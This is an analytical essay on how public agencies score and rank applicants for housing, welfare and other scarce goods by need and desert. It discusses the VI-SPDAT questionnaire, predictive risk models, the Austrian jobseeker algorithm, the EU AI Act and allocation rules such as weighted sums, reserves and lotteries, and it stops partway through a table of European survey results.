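For years the usual way to rank homeless people in the United States was a questionnaire called the Vulnerability Index–Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool, or VI-SPDAT. A case manager asks about the person's housing history, health, use of emergency services and risky behaviour. Each answer earns points, which add up to an "acuity score" (The Markup, 2023). In many places a score of 8 or more leads to permanent supportive housing, a subsidised home with long-term services. People who score below 8 get shorter help or none. The tool's designers deliberately rejected desert as a criterion. OrgCode, one of the two firms behind it, wanted to get away from housing "as a reward for good behavior".

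In practice, the score measures the need that a person is willing to disclose to a case manager. The Los Angeles Times (2023) found that the county told case managers not to volunteer the score or any explanation of how it worked. An applicant who hid her drug use to seem like a good tenant would unknowingly lower her own score.

CESTTRR's *Coordinated Entry System Triage Tool Research and Refinement* (2023) reports on a three-year project in Los Angeles that tested how well the answers predict harm. The team linked 71,747 assessments to county records for the following two years and looked for "adverse events", which covered emergency or inpatient hospital visits, psychiatric crises, jail or probation, diagnoses of addiction, and death. When a person who had such an event was compared with one who did not, the first had the higher score only 54 per cent of the time, against the 50 per cent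 expected by chance.

By the team's measure, the tool also missed about 60 per cent of Black people and about 57 per cent of Latino people who later had an adverse event, compared with 54 per cent of white people who did. In *Chronically Inaccurate?*, Rehn (2026) found a similar pattern in 57,767 records from Utah. People of colour, men, older people and veterans scored lower than others, yet people of colour who did not get housing had one of the highest rates of return to shelters. Scores were also less consistent when a different assessor repeated the interview.

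Homeless Hub (2021) suggests that one reason, for Black women, may be that they use formal healthcare less and are reluctant to report illegal behaviour. Someone who distrusts hospitals and the police has good reason to answer "no" to many of the questions.

The Los Angeles team then reweighted the questions. Nine were enough statistically, but the team used 19 because an advisory board, most of whose members had been homeless, and a group of local officials and funders thought others were important. The new version ranks pairs correctly 60 per cent of the time and cuts the racial gaps to under one percentage point. A version built only for accuracy reached 64 per cent but kept gaps in favour of white people.

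All these figures concern events that the county records, so they don't show how well the questionnaire measures present suffering, which no county database contains. OrgCode announced in December 2020 that it would phase out the questionnaire, but an estimated two-thirds of local homelessness agencies were still using it when KFF Health News investigated.

### Predicting harm from records

When the Los Angeles researchers gave a model about a hundred facts, most of them from county files, it ranked pairs correctly 83 per cent of the time. That is a strong argument for using records instead of interviews. Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, had already made the change. In August 2020 it replaced the VI-SPDAT with the Allegheny Housing Assessment, three models that read county data on matters such as health care, jail and past homelessness. They estimate the chance of three events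 in the next twelve months:

- a stay in jail;
- a hospital stay for mental illness or addiction, paid for by Medicaid;
- four or more emergency-room visits, paid for by Medicaid.

The county combines the three estimates into a score from 1 to 10. Small details in these definitions change who counts as needy. If Marta went to the emergency room three times in a year because she could not breathe, she would count the same as someone who never went. If she had no Medicaid, ten visits would not count either. Going to jail counts as a sign of need, although it might count against her in a system based on desert.

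Cheng, Drayton and colleagues, in *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing*, calculated the new score for people who had also taken the old questionnaire. The correlation was 0.218, where 1 means the two scores rank people in the same order and 0 means they are unrelated. The county had used both to find its most vulnerable residents, but the two led it to largely different people, so it changed its working definition of need when it changed its software.

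White applicants averaged 8.4 and Black applicants 7.5 on the questionnaire, whereas the two groups received similar scores from the new models. But the racial gap in who got help hardly changed. Before the switch, 17.6 per cent of white and 14.5 per cent of Black applicants enrolled with a housing provider, and afterwards 23.3 and 19.5 per cent did. Among people whom staff ranked by the models' score, the two groups enrolled at similar rates. The gap came mainly from people with limited records, for whom staff used a short survey and counted whichever score was higher. White applicants took that survey about twice as often as Black applicants. Cheng and colleagues treat the survey's effect as uncertain, because only 399 people took it and other eligibility rules, such as those on long-term homelessness, may also explain some of the gap.

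The county has since built another model, to find patients for a small psychiatric team that works on the streets. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Introducing the Allegheny County Street Stabilization Team* (2026), the model estimates the chance of involuntary hospitalisation, jail, fatal overdose, and contact with shelters or outreach workers. In tests on past data, 89 of the 100 people it ranked highest had at least one of these outcomes within a year, compared with 48 per cent of all the homeless residents who qualified for the team. A simple rule of thumb picked people who had recently been in jail, in shelters and in treatment, and 70 per cent of them had at least one of the outcomes.

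Street nurses and crisis workers also looked at the top 30 names. They knew 19 and thought 10 of those suitable; the other nine already had help that the model had not captured. The remaining 11 might be people every service had overlooked, or they might be mistakes. The county takes this mixture as a good sign, but a check of 30 names can't show whether it is one.

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services warns that its data may miss newcomers, people who have not used services, and care that most private insurers paid for. At a Harvard webinar covered in Route Fifty's *Can AI help government prevent homelessness?*, Janey Rountree of the California Policy Lab, a university research institute, said that many people become homeless after sleeping on other people's sofas. Her institute built a model that searches Los Angeles County's health, benefits and arrest records for people about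 to lose their housing. Peter sleeps on other people's sofas, but he is in fair health and has a clean record, so he might not appear in any of those records.

### Risk, suffering and benefit

The three applicants below are invented. The percentages are their chances of a serious crisis in the coming year.

| Applicant | Present condition | Risk without a flat | Risk with a flat | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
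| Marta | In a car, struggling to breathe | 40% | 25% | 15 points |
| Dean | In a shelter, often in jail, says he is coping | 85% | 75% | 10 points |
| Lucy | In a shelter after leaving a violent partner | 50% | 15% | 35 points |

Marta is suffering most now, Dean is at the highest risk, and Lucy would gain most from the flat. A city could describe any of the three as having the greatest need. If it chooses Dean, the most likely reason is that risk is the easiest to compute, since a model can learn it from old records. Measuring suffering requires asking people and believing them. Old records are not enough to measure benefit either, because they don't show what would have happened to the same person without help.

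*Discretionary Trees*, by Pokharel, Das and Fowler, examines caseworkers' decisions about homeless households in St. Louis between 2007 and 2014, before the city had a scoring formula. The caseworkers faced conflicting aims, because federal guidance asked agencies to put vulnerable people first, while the agencies' funding depended on keeping people from becoming homeless again. Simple rules reproduced about three-quarters of the caseworkers' decisions. In 688 other cases, the rules pointed to an emergency shelter, but the caseworker gave the household longer-term transitional housing. These households were less vulnerable than average, but statistical estimates suggest that they gained more than average from transitional housing. Because those estimates came from a model, the result shows that caseworkers and the model largely agreed, and is only indirect evidence that the households did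 better.

Randomised trials give better evidence of benefit. The Los Angeles prevention programme offers money and a case manager to people on its high-risk list. Those who enrolled were 71 per cent less likely to enter a shelter or meet a street outreach team within 18 months than similar people who didn't, according to California Policy Lab's *New Report*. But people who respond to a cold call from the county and sign up may be better organised than those who ignore it, which could explain some of the difference. Since February 2023 the programme has chosen at random whom to contact, because it can't help everyone on the list, and the California Policy Lab (2024) expects to be able to analyse the results in 2027. The trial will show whether the programme works on average. To rank Marta, Dean and Lucy by benefit, the city would also need to know whom the programme helps most, which takes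 far more data.

### Judging poverty by the roof

In many poorer countries most people work informally, so a welfare agency has no payslips to check. It may use a proxy means test, which estimates a household's living standard from things an official can see, such as the roof, the floor, a refrigerator and the number of children. The agency first surveys a few thousand households and records everything they consume. A statistician then works out how well the visible facts predict consumption and uses the results to build a formula. Officials collect only these facts from everyone else, and the formula turns them into a score. Households below a cut-off get the benefit.

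A welfare test that treats low consumption as need, and estimates consumption from possessions, can detect long-term poverty but not a sudden disaster, because possessions change slowly. A family whose main earner died last week still has the same roof. People may also own things out of necessity rather than wealth. Human Rights Watch reported in 2023 that Jordan's cash transfer programme used 57 indicators, including car ownership and electricity use. But a poor family may keep an old car because the nearest water is miles away.

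In 2018, Caitlin Brown, Martin Ravallion and Dominique van de Walle tested such formulas on survey data from nine African countries. The formulas were good at screening out people who were not poor, but also excluded many who were. They then assumed a budget large enough to end poverty if the government knew everyone's true consumption. Even with that budget, none of the methods they tried reduced the poverty rate by more than about a quarter. Paying everybody the same amount did nearly as well. In another study, the three economists found that about three-quarters of underweight women and undernourished children in sub-Saharan Africa live outside the poorest fifth of households, so a test that selects poor households will miss many of them.

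In 2012, Vivi Alatas and colleagues published an experiment in 640 Indonesian villages that compared the formula with neighbours' own rankings. When poverty was measured by consumption, the formula misclassified about 30 per cent of households and the neighbours about 33 per cent. Yet the villagers were more satisfied with their own lists, which also came closer to how households rated themselves. They seem to have had a different idea of poverty from the economists, and it is not obvious that the economists' idea was better.

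### Records of work, search and fault

Need has consequences that researchers can look for later, such as a hospital stay, but they have to infer desert from records of what people did. Agencies made most of those records for other purposes.

Contribution records are the most reliable of these measures. They accurately show what a person and their employers paid in, but that amount depends heavily on access to regular, formal work. Effort counts only to the extent that it led to recorded wages, and a gap may come from illness, unpaid care, prison or cleaning houses for cash. Homelessness is a poor guide to whether someone has worked. An earlier study cited in *Employment and Earnings Before, During, and After Experiencing Homelessness* (Caprara, Gross and von Wachter, 2026) found that three-quarters of people who received homeless services in Los Angeles County had worked before, and about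 one in five worked while receiving them.

Job-search logs seem to track effort more closely, though imperfectly. In Britain, many unemployed people claiming Universal Credit, the main means-tested benefit, must spend up to 35 hours a week looking for work and record it in an online journal. In Switzerland, where caseworkers set each jobseeker a monthly number of applications, Patrick Arni and Amelie Schiprowski found in 2019 that requiring one more application shortened unemployment by about 3 per cent. But their method relied on some caseworkers demanding more applications than others, which means that two equally determined people can have different logs because they have different caseworkers. Logs also favour people who have a good internet connection and write fluently. Now that a language model can draft an application in seconds, the number of applications is a weaker sign of effort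 than it used to be.

Recorded causes of hardship are the weakest of the three. In the United States, a worker who was laid off can usually claim unemployment insurance, while one who quit without good cause usually can't. The employer reports the reason, and in most states it pays higher taxes if many of its former workers claim, so it has an incentive to describe a departure as the worker's fault. An eviction record may list unpaid rent as the cause but not why the tenant stopped paying. Marta's last employer might have recorded that she "left voluntarily", which is true but doesn't mention her father.

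Responsibility is harder to observe than income because it depends on what a person could reasonably have done instead, and no document establishes that the way a payslip establishes earnings. To judge whether Marta was responsible for leaving work, an official would have to know whether anyone else could have looked after her father, what a paid carer would have cost, and how much of this she understood at the time.

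This causes a particular problem for machine learning. The Los Angeles team could test their questionnaire by checking who later went to hospital, but no later event reveals whether Marta was to blame. A program could learn to imitate officials' past decisions about blame, and its developers could report how often it matched them, but they could not find out whether the officials had been right.

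### Comparing people in the same circumstances

The economist John Roemer proposed a partial remedy in the 1990s. Society first agrees on a list of circumstances for which it will not hold people responsible, such as their parents' income or a disability. Statisticians then sort people into "types" that share the same circumstances. They rank each person only against others of the same type, and treat people at the same percentile of their types as having made the same degree of effort. Roemer's reason is that a disadvantaged type's circumstances may lower the figures of all its members, and no member should be held responsible for that.

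Suppose the city puts people who spent ten years or more caring for a relative in one type, and healthy people without such duties in another. Marta has contributed for five years, the median for the first type, and Peter for thirty, the median for the second. Because each is at the median of their type, the method treats their efforts as equal. It might credit a carer with nine years of contributions with more effort than Peter.

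This corrects for a disadvantage that most members of a type share, as long as the city has recorded it. Any circumstance missing from the list counts as effort, so if the city leaves out chronic illness, a sick carer will look lazier than a healthy one. But a longer list can leave too few people in each type. Ten yes-or-no circumstances make 1,024 types, so 5,000 applicants would leave an average of fewer than five in each. Paolo Brunori, Paul Hufe and Daniel Mahler let an algorithm choose which circumstances matter enough to divide people by. They use it to measure inequality across whole countries, where a mistake about one person matters much less than in a queue for housing.

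Luck also affects differences within each type. Two men with Peter's background may differ by eight years of contributions because one man's factory closed. The method also cannot correct a bad record, so a carer who worked for cash will still seem to have done nothing. Some critics also object to treating the middle of every type as equal. If people in one type did try less hard, and could have tried harder, the method would hide it. The method is therefore better suited to checking a whole scheme, such as whether carers are losing out, than to scoring each applicant.

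### The Austrian jobseeker algorithm

Some predictions measure neither need nor desert. Austria's public employment service, the AMS, developed a model in the late 2010s to sort unemployed people by their chance of finding work. People went into group A if they had at least a 66 per cent chance of working for 90 days within the next seven months. They went into group C if they had less than a 25 per cent chance of working for 180 days within two years. Everyone else was in group B. The service planned to concentrate expensive help such as training on group B. Group A could probably manage without it, and group C would get cheaper counselling and support.

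In 2018 the AMS published one version of the model, a logistic regression. It adds up a number for each fact about a person and converts the total into a probability. These are some of its numbers:

| Fact about the jobseeker | Effect on the total |
|---|---|
| Woman | −0.14 |
| Aged 30 to 49 | −0.13 |
| Aged 50 or over | −0.70 |
| Health impairment | −0.67 |
| Caring duties (counted only for women) | −0.15 |

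Suppose Marta and Peter both registered as unemployed. Marta would lose 0.94 for being a woman of 41 in poor health, and Peter would lose 0.70 for being 58. All else being equal, her odds of finding work would be about 39 per cent of those of a healthy man under 30, and Peter's about 50 per cent. These deductions don't measure desert, because neither of them chose their age and Marta didn't choose her poor health. They don't measure need either, or at least the service did not use them that way, since the people with the worst prospects would have lost access to the most expensive help.

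The plan was based on expected benefit and assumed that training most helps people with middling chances of finding work. That may be true, but the model didn't test it, because it predicted whether people would find work, not how much training would improve their chances. Kuppler and colleagues drew this distinction for employment agencies in general.

Critics called the model discriminatory. Johannes Kopf, one of the AMS's two directors, replied that it described how employers already treated women and older people. This is a reasonable defence of the prediction, since a model that ignored discrimination would overestimate women's chances, but it does little to justify how the service planned to use it. If employers turn Marta down because she is ill, that could just as well be a reason to spend more on her. Austria's data protection authority prohibited the system in August 2020, and the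 national launch planned for January 2021 did not take place. The case went through the courts for years.

### What European law forbids

The European Union's AI Act limits how far an agency can go in measuring desert. Since February 2025 it has banned some forms of "social scoring" by public bodies and companies. The ban covers AI systems that evaluate people over time based on their "social behaviour" or their known, inferred or predicted personal characteristics. Such a score is illegal if it leads to people being treated badly in settings "unrelated to the contexts in which the data was originally generated or collected", or in a way that is "unjustified or disproportionate to their social behaviour or its gravity".

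A housing office would probably break the first condition if it used AI to mark Peter down for unpaid parking fines or angry posts online, and the second if it used AI to bar him from housing for life because he missed one appointment.

The Act still allows most ordinary benefit conditions, because its preamble exempts lawful evaluations that authorities carry out for a specific purpose. An agency can still base a pension on contributions, require jobseekers to look for work, reduce a benefit proportionately if they don't, and check a claim for fraud against relevant records. In each case the agency judges conduct that bears on the benefit. Many such rules fall outside the Act altogether, because the Act doesn't count a program as an AI system if it only applies rules written by people, such as Germany's pension formula.

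The difficult cases concern which data count as relevant. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines give the example of a labour agency that uses AI to decide which unemployed people should get state support. They treat age and education as relevant, but object to adding marital status, chronic illness or addiction from sources with no apparent connection to the purpose. The Austrian model might have been acceptable under the guidelines, because the health impairments it used affect whether a person can work and the employment service had recorded them for that reason. Extra priority for housing applicants who volunteer is harder to classify. An applicant who submits a charity's letter has supplied the information for that purpose, but a city would find it much harder to defend a score based on public spirit it had inferred from her library card and her phone's location.

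## Combining need and desert in one rule

An office that has scored applicants on need and desert still has to choose between one with a high need score and one with a long record of contributions. It can use several kinds of rule, which often select different people from the same list.

Suppose five households compete for two flats. The office has scored each household out of 100 for need and for contribution. Contribution stands in for desert here, although contribution records have faults.

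| Household | Need | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| P | 90 | 10 |
| Q | 70 | 60 |
| R | 50 | 90 |
| S | 85 | 30 |
| T | 40 | 100 |

P is in much the same position as Marta, and T in much the same position as Peter. Q comes third on both measures.

### Adding the scores together

A weighted sum gives each household a single score:

score = w × need + (1 − w) × contribution

The weight w lies between 0 and 1, and a higher w makes need count for more. At w = 0.6, for example, Q scores 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 60 = 66.

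| Household | w = 0.5 | w = 0.6 | w = 0.7 | w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50 | 58 | 66 | 74 |
| Q | 65 | 66 | 67 | 68 |
| R | 70 | 66 | 62 | 58 |
| S | 57.5 | 63 | 68.5 | 74 |
| T | 70 | 64 | 58 | 52 |
| **Winners** | R and T | Q and R | Q and S | P and S |

Raising w from 0.5 to 0.8 replaces both winners, and all the changes happen between about 0.57 and 0.71. Whether councillors set w at 0.2 or 0.5 makes no difference to these households, but moving it from 0.62 to 0.64 takes a flat from R and gives it to S. The office can't see this from the formula, so it has to try different weights on real applications before it adopts one.

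The weight w sets an exchange rate between need and contribution. One point of need counts as much as w ÷ (1 − w) points of contribution, which is 1.5 points at w = 0.6 and 4 points at w = 0.8. Most people would find it easier to say how many years of contributions should count as much as a serious illness than to choose a value for w.

The weighted sum uses everything the office has measured, and anyone can check the arithmetic. But a large enough contribution can make up for any shortfall in need. At w = 0.5, T gets a flat and P does not, although P's need score is more than twice T's.

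Hospitals have used sums of this kind in emergencies. *Fair Allocation of Vaccines, Ventilators and Antiviral Treatments* (Pathak, Sönmez and colleagues, 2020) describes a point system for ventilators that Douglas White and colleagues proposed in 2009 and that several hundred American hospitals had adopted by the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. Patients get one to four points each for their short-term chances of survival, their long-term chances and their age, and those with the lowest totals come first. A patient under 41 gets two points fewer than one in their sixties, and a patient with an organ failure score below 6 gets two points fewer than one with a score between 10 and 12. The system therefore treats these two differences as equally important, but Pathak and colleagues object that age and organ failure have no common unit.

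### How the scales affect the result

The effect of a weight depends on how the office measured the things it is weighing. Suppose 100 contribution points stand for forty years of paying in, and the office decides that 24 years is enough for anyone. It caps contribution at 60 points and leaves w at 0.6. R and T fall to 60 points, level with Q, and the total scores become:

| P | Q | R | S | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
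| 58 | 66 | 54 | 63 | 48 |

The flats now go to Q and S instead of Q and R. Nobody changed the weight, but R lost a flat because of a choice that might appear in the project's records as a technical adjustment.

The spread of the scores matters too. A weight of 0.5 gives the flats to the two biggest contributors, even though it sounds neutral. Contribution scores run from 10 to 100 and need scores only from 40 to 90, so differences in contribution affect the ranking more. If the office rescaled both scores so that the lowest of the five households got 0 and the highest got 100, Q and S would get the flats at w = 0.5. The drawback is that each household's score would then depend on who else had applied.

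A straight-line score also treats a rise in need from 40 to 50 as equal to a rise from 80 to 90. Prioritarians, who think that helping people matters more the worse off they are, would reject that. One way to reflect their view is to square the need score and divide the result by 100. At w = 0.6, this change also gives the flats to Q and S instead of Q and R.

A weighted sum makes sense only if a gap of ten points means the same thing at every level and for every person. Homelessness questionnaires and risk models are unlikely to meet that standard. Pathak and colleagues give the example of Massachusetts's pandemic guidelines, which scored children and adults by different methods because the adult measures are unreliable for children. The guidelines then ranked everyone together on the resulting points, as if a point meant the same for both groups.

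### Rules without an exchange rate

Several other rules avoid setting a price for need in units of contribution.

| Rule | Who gets the two flats | Winners |
|---|---|---|
| Strict priority for need | The two households with the highest need | P and S |
| Contribution as a tie-breaker | The households in the highest band of need, with contribution deciding within a band | P and S with narrow bands, Q and S with wide ones |
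| Need floor, then contribution | The two highest contributors among households with a need of at least 60 | Q and S |
| Separate budgets | The household with the highest need and the household with the highest contribution | P and T |
| Lottery | Two households drawn at random from the k that are eligible, each with a chance of 2 ÷ k | Any two |

Strict priority suits people who believe that no amount of past work could outweigh a more serious need. It uses only the order of the need scores, so the size of the gaps between them doesn't have to mean anything. But it lets tiny differences in need decide who comes first. A household with a need score of 86 and no contributions would come before one with a score of 85 and forty years of contributions, even if the office's need scores were routinely wrong by five points.

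A group with strict priority can also use up the whole supply. During planning for influenza pandemics, task forces in New York and Minnesota considered putting key workers first for ventilators. One argument was reciprocity, the idea that people who have served others deserve something in return. Another was that society would need these workers back at work, which is a reason based on future benefit rather than desert. Both states dropped the idea because they feared that key workers might take all the ventilators and leave none for anyone else, including children. Pathak and colleagues blame the single ranking, because planners who use one list for every ventilator can't give a group priority for some of them without giving it priority for all.

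Using desert only as a tie-breaker is a more cautious way to include it. No two of the five households have the same need score, so contribution makes no difference unless the office groups the scores into bands. With bands of ten points, P and S still win. If the office treats everyone from 67 to 100 as equally needy, P, Q and S tie, and Q and S win on contribution. The width of the bands therefore has a similar effect to a weight on contribution, though few people would recognise it as a moral choice.

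Tie-breakers also tend to be vague. Guidelines developed in Pittsburgh broke ties in favour of younger patients and people whose work was vital to the public health response, but did not cover a tie between a young patient and an older nurse. Arizona's guidelines listed several possible tie-breakers, including being a child, a health worker, pregnant or the only carer for a dependant, but did not rank them. Anyone who turned such a list into software would have to choose the order.

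With a need floor, contribution matters only among people whose need is already serious. English councils do something similar when, among the groups the law requires them to prefer, they favour applicants who work or volunteer. The floor fits the view that desert may decide who gets a flat when there aren't enough, but only among people who badly need one. Unlike a tie-breaker with several bands, it ignores differences in need once a household has qualified, which is why P loses to Q despite a need score of 90.

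An exact floor is hard to justify, as Kuppler and colleagues point out about need thresholds in general. A household with a need of 59 and a contribution of 100 gets nothing, while one with 60 and 31 would take S's flat. Lowering the floor to 50 gives the flats to Q and R, and raising it to 75 gives them to P and S. So the office has replaced an argument about w with an argument about the floor. That may still be an improvement, because people can discuss a floor by describing the circumstances of households just above and below it.

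### Dividing the places or drawing lots

With separate budgets, the office sets aside one flat for need and one for contribution. The flats go to P and T, who each rank highest on one of the two measures, and Q, who does fairly well on both, gets nothing. No weighted sum can give flats to both P and T, because any weight that helps one of them hurts the other.

Pathak and colleagues call this a reserve system and recommend it over a single ranking. The office divides the places into categories, decides how many belong to each, and ranks the applicants separately for each category. German universities have filled up to a fifth of their places by waiting time, up to another fifth by school-leaving results and the rest by their own criteria. The office can also publish the lowest score that won a place in each category, so applicants can check their own result. In a pandemic, a hospital could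 reserve a tenth of its ventilators for key workers and leave the others open to everyone. This would have addressed the concern in New York and Minnesota.

When one person qualifies in two categories of a reserve system, the order in which the categories are filled can decide who else gets a place. Suppose T withdraws and a new household, U, applies with 95 on both measures. If the office fills the need place first, U takes it and the contribution place goes to R. If it fills the contribution place first, U takes that one and the need place goes to P. The office also needs a rule for places that nobody in a category can use. *Do Black and Indigenous Communities Receive their Fair Share of Vaccines* (2020) examines a scheme that reserves 20 or 40 per cent of vaccine doses for people in deprived areas and returns any left over to the general queue.

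Households can also be ranked by only one of their scores. *From fair predictions to just decisions?* mentions ranking people by their lowest score, which here favours Q and R, or by their highest, which puts T first and leaves P and R tied for the other flat. Ranking by the lowest score favours households with a reasonable claim on both grounds, while ranking by the highest favours those with one outstanding claim and is therefore more like having separate budgets.

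*Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) defends lotteries, drawing on the philosopher John Broome's idea that fairness requires giving everyone with a claim some chance, even though most will lose. If all five households are eligible, each has a 40 per cent chance. If only those with a need of at least 60 can enter, P, Q and S each have a chance of about 67 per cent.

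The office could also give people with higher scores a better chance. At w = 0.6, chances in proportion to the scores would be about 42 per cent for Q and R, 40 per cent for S and T, and 37 per cent for P, because the scores are close. Under the ordinary ranking, T is certain to lose by two points, although the office could easily have mismeasured T by that much.

A lottery is harder to defend when one applicant is in much greater danger than another. If Marta lost a draw and died in her car that winter, few people would accept that she had been given a fair chance. Lotteries are most attractive when applicants have similarly strong claims, or when their scores are too unreliable to rank.

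### The paradox of prioritisation

The choice of rule also affects groups that the rule never mentions. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, compared two schemes. In their hierarchical scheme, an agency serves everyone in the top category before moving to the next, and draws lots within the category where the places run out. In their weighted scheme, each category gets a fixed share of the places:

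places for category i = (weight of category i ÷ sum of all weights) × total places

Despite the name, this is a form of separate budgets, not a weighted sum of scores. People could confuse the two in a public debate. A resident who wants need to count for "70 per cent" might mean w = 0.7, which gives both flats to Q and S, or might mean that seven in every ten flats should go to the neediest.

Moon and Guha used public counts of people in the shelters of a large North American city in October 2024. They divided the people into families and single adults, and then by whether they had claimed refugee status. Under the hierarchy, families came first for permanent housing. Under the weighted scheme, families got 70 per cent of the places and single adults 30 per cent, a split the researchers chose arbitrarily. Neither scheme took account of refugee status, but refugees did better under both because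 more of them were in families.

When there were places for only 5 per cent of the shelter population, the hierarchy gave places to 5.5 per cent of refugees and 4.4 per cent of other people. The gap is only about one percentage point, but it means refugees had a 26 per cent better chance of getting a place. The weighted scheme cut that advantage to 13 per cent.

As places become very scarce, the absolute gap shrinks, because hardly anyone in either group gets housing. The relative gap under the hierarchy grows until the city houses only families, then stays level. The paradox in the title is that an agency ranks people to use scarce places well, but the relative disadvantage of those lower down is greatest when places are scarcest. With fixed shares, the relative gap stays roughly constant until one category has all the places it can use.

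The paper calls the possible disparities "explosive", which is too strong for its own example. Once only people in the top category get places, the ratio between two groups' chances depends on the share of each group in that category, and reducing the number of places further doesn't change it. The ratio becomes enormous only when one group is almost absent from the top category. That could easily happen with desert. If a city ranked people strictly by years of contributions, hardly any recent refugees would be near the top, and they would have almost no chance of a place however many of them were in need.

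The two schemes also respond differently to new arrivals. Suppose there are only enough places for some of the 100 people in a category. If ten more people join a higher category, the hierarchy gives them ten of those places, and everyone in the lower category becomes ten percentage points less likely to get one. With fixed shares, the new arrivals compete only with others in their own category. This protects the lower category, but it makes less sense if the new arrivals are in greater need than anyone else in the queue.

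Moon and Guha modelled a single round of allocation and assumed that places a category could not use would stay empty. A real city would try to avoid that. A different split would also have produced a different gap. More importantly, a gap between refugees and others does not show that either scheme is unfair. If families do need permanent housing more urgently, the fixed shares reduce the gap by giving places to people who need them less. The researchers accept that agencies may have to prioritise. Agencies can use their calculation to see how much a particular order disadvantages the people ranked lowest before adopting it.

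### Why fairness metrics cannot choose the weight

It would be convenient if the weight could come from the fairness tests that computer scientists already run. Most of these metrics compare groups, such as men and women. One of the best known, equality of true positive rates, requires

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, group a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, group b)

Y is a person's actual status and Ŷ is the program's prediction of it. If Y = 1 means that someone is in serious need, the program has to identify the same proportion of needy men as of needy women. Other metrics compare how often the predictions are correct for each group, or how often the people the program selects are actually in serious need.

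Somebody has to decide what Y should be before any of these tests can be used. Suppose the office measures need and contribution perfectly. It then correctly identifies the households with the highest scores, which are R and T at w = 0.5 and P and S at w = 0.8. Its error rate is zero for every group at both weights, so the metrics don't distinguish between them, even though the flats go to entirely different households.

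Another kind of metric, demographic parity, ignores errors and compares how many people in each group the program selects. That number does change with w. If women head P, Q and S and men head R and T, then w = 0.6 gives one flat to each sex, while 0.5 gives both to men and 0.7 gives both to women. But an office that chose 0.6 to balance the sexes would not have learned how much a year of contributions should count against an illness, and next month's applicants might require a different w for the same balance.

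Kuppler and colleagues trace demographic parity to luck egalitarianism, because it removes differences that come from characteristics people did not choose. This can usefully correct a desert score, but it can have the wrong effect when the aim is to meet need. If discrimination makes it harder for women to find work, more women than men will need help, and a program that selects both at the same rate will miss some women who need it.

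### Fair predictions and just decisions

Kuppler and colleagues therefore want to separate fairness from justice. In their terms, a prediction is fair if its errors don't fall more heavily on some people than on others, and a decision is just if it follows a well-justified principle such as need or desert. They think the program should describe the world accurately, including its injustices, and the allocation rule should correct those injustices.

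*From fair predictions to just decisions?* sets a stricter standard for predictions than most. It argues that errors should be unrelated to any characteristic, not only those that discrimination law protects. If a program systematically underestimated the needs of left-handed people, they would have a legitimate complaint, since they can't apply for welfare elsewhere. Developers can look for such patterns by testing how well recorded characteristics predict the program's errors, though they can't test characteristics that nobody recorded.

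With this separation, the data team is clearly responsible for mistakes in the need and contribution scores, and the council, or whoever else has the authority, for w. It also prevents a common evasion, in which an agency responds to a complaint about its priorities by announcing that its model has passed a bias audit.

Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2023), in *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers*, object that predictions have no effect on anyone until somebody acts on them, so fairness must belong to the whole system. Their main example is a bank that predicts the probability p that a customer will repay a loan. The bank earns α if the customer repays, loses β if not, and could earn γ by investing the money elsewhere. It makes the most money on average by lending whenever

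p > (β + γ) ÷ (α + β)

Suppose β is 80 and γ is zero. If α is 20, the bank lends to anyone whose probability of repaying is above 80 per cent. If it raises its interest rate so that α is 40, the threshold falls to about 67 per cent. The predictions are the same, but the bank now accepts more people. This may widen or narrow the gap between two groups' acceptance rates, so a system can pass a fairness test at one threshold and fail it at the other.

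The same thing happens with the five households. Suppose the office records S's need as 75 when it is really 85. At w = 0.5 the mistake does no harm, because S would not have got a flat anyway. At w = 0.7 S misses out on a flat, which goes to P instead. If the office tends to make this mistake about people who avoid doctors, how much it harms them depends on w. The data team can't report that harm until it knows w, and the council needs to know about the mistake to choose w responsibly.

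Choosing what to predict is also difficult. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) cites an ethnographic study by Samir Passi and Solon Barocas, who found that data scientists settle on a target through judgement and negotiation. It also discusses work showing that recorded risk depends on past decisions. For example, if a city has always housed people with lung disease quickly, its records may show that they rarely end up in hospital. A program trained on those records could rate Marta as low risk, even though people like her stayed out of hospital because the city had given them flats.

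Some researchers deliberately combine the two tasks. *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (2026) builds principles for sharing resources into the training of the prediction model. It treats the number of people the model correctly identifies in each group as the benefit to be shared. This may produce a better allocation between groups than correcting the results afterwards. The disadvantage for a public agency is that a judgement about who should get help is then inside the model, where councillors and applicants are less likely to find it.

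These objections show that an agency can't certify its predictions as fair and then choose any weight it likes, but not that data scientists should choose the weight instead. Scantamburlo and colleagues leave the decision-maker to choose the fairness standard and how much to sacrifice for it, because modellers usually lack both the authority and the knowledge of the context. They expect modellers to supply the information the decision-maker needs. For the housing office, that would mean showing the council who wins and loses under each weight it is considering, and how those results change if the scores are wrong by the usual amount.

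## Finding out what the public believes

A council that can see who wins under each rule may want to know what residents think before it chooses one. It could ask them whether Marta or Peter should have the last flat, but the answers would be hard to interpret because residents can choose the same person for different reasons. Suppose three residents choose Peter. Joan thinks public housing is for people who have paid in, and that illness is a matter for the health service. Karim thinks illness and contributions both count, but that thirty years of contributions count for more than a lung disease. Lena thinks only need should count, but suspects Marta of exaggerating hers.

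Joan disagrees with Marta's supporters about the principle, Karim about the weight and Lena about the facts. A letter from Marta's doctor could change Lena's mind but not Joan's. If the council recorded three votes for contribution and set up its software to match, Lena's suspicion of one applicant would count against every later applicant with a short work record.

### Agreement on both principles

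The European Social Survey's *Justice and Fairness in Europe* gives results from 27 countries. In 2018 and 2019, interviewers asked people about four principles, each worded as a statement beginning "A society is fair when". People answered on a five-point scale from strong agreement to strong disagreement.

| Principle | How the statement continued | Share who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | "income and wealth are equally distributed among all people" | From 23% in Norway to 78% in Portugal |
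| Equity | "hard-working people earn more than others" | From almost 70% in the Czech Republic to over 90% in Austria |
| Need | it "takes care of those who are poor and in need", whatever they give back | Over half everywhere except the Czech Republic |
| Status | people from families with high social status "enjoy privileges in their lives" | At most 30%, in Slovakia |

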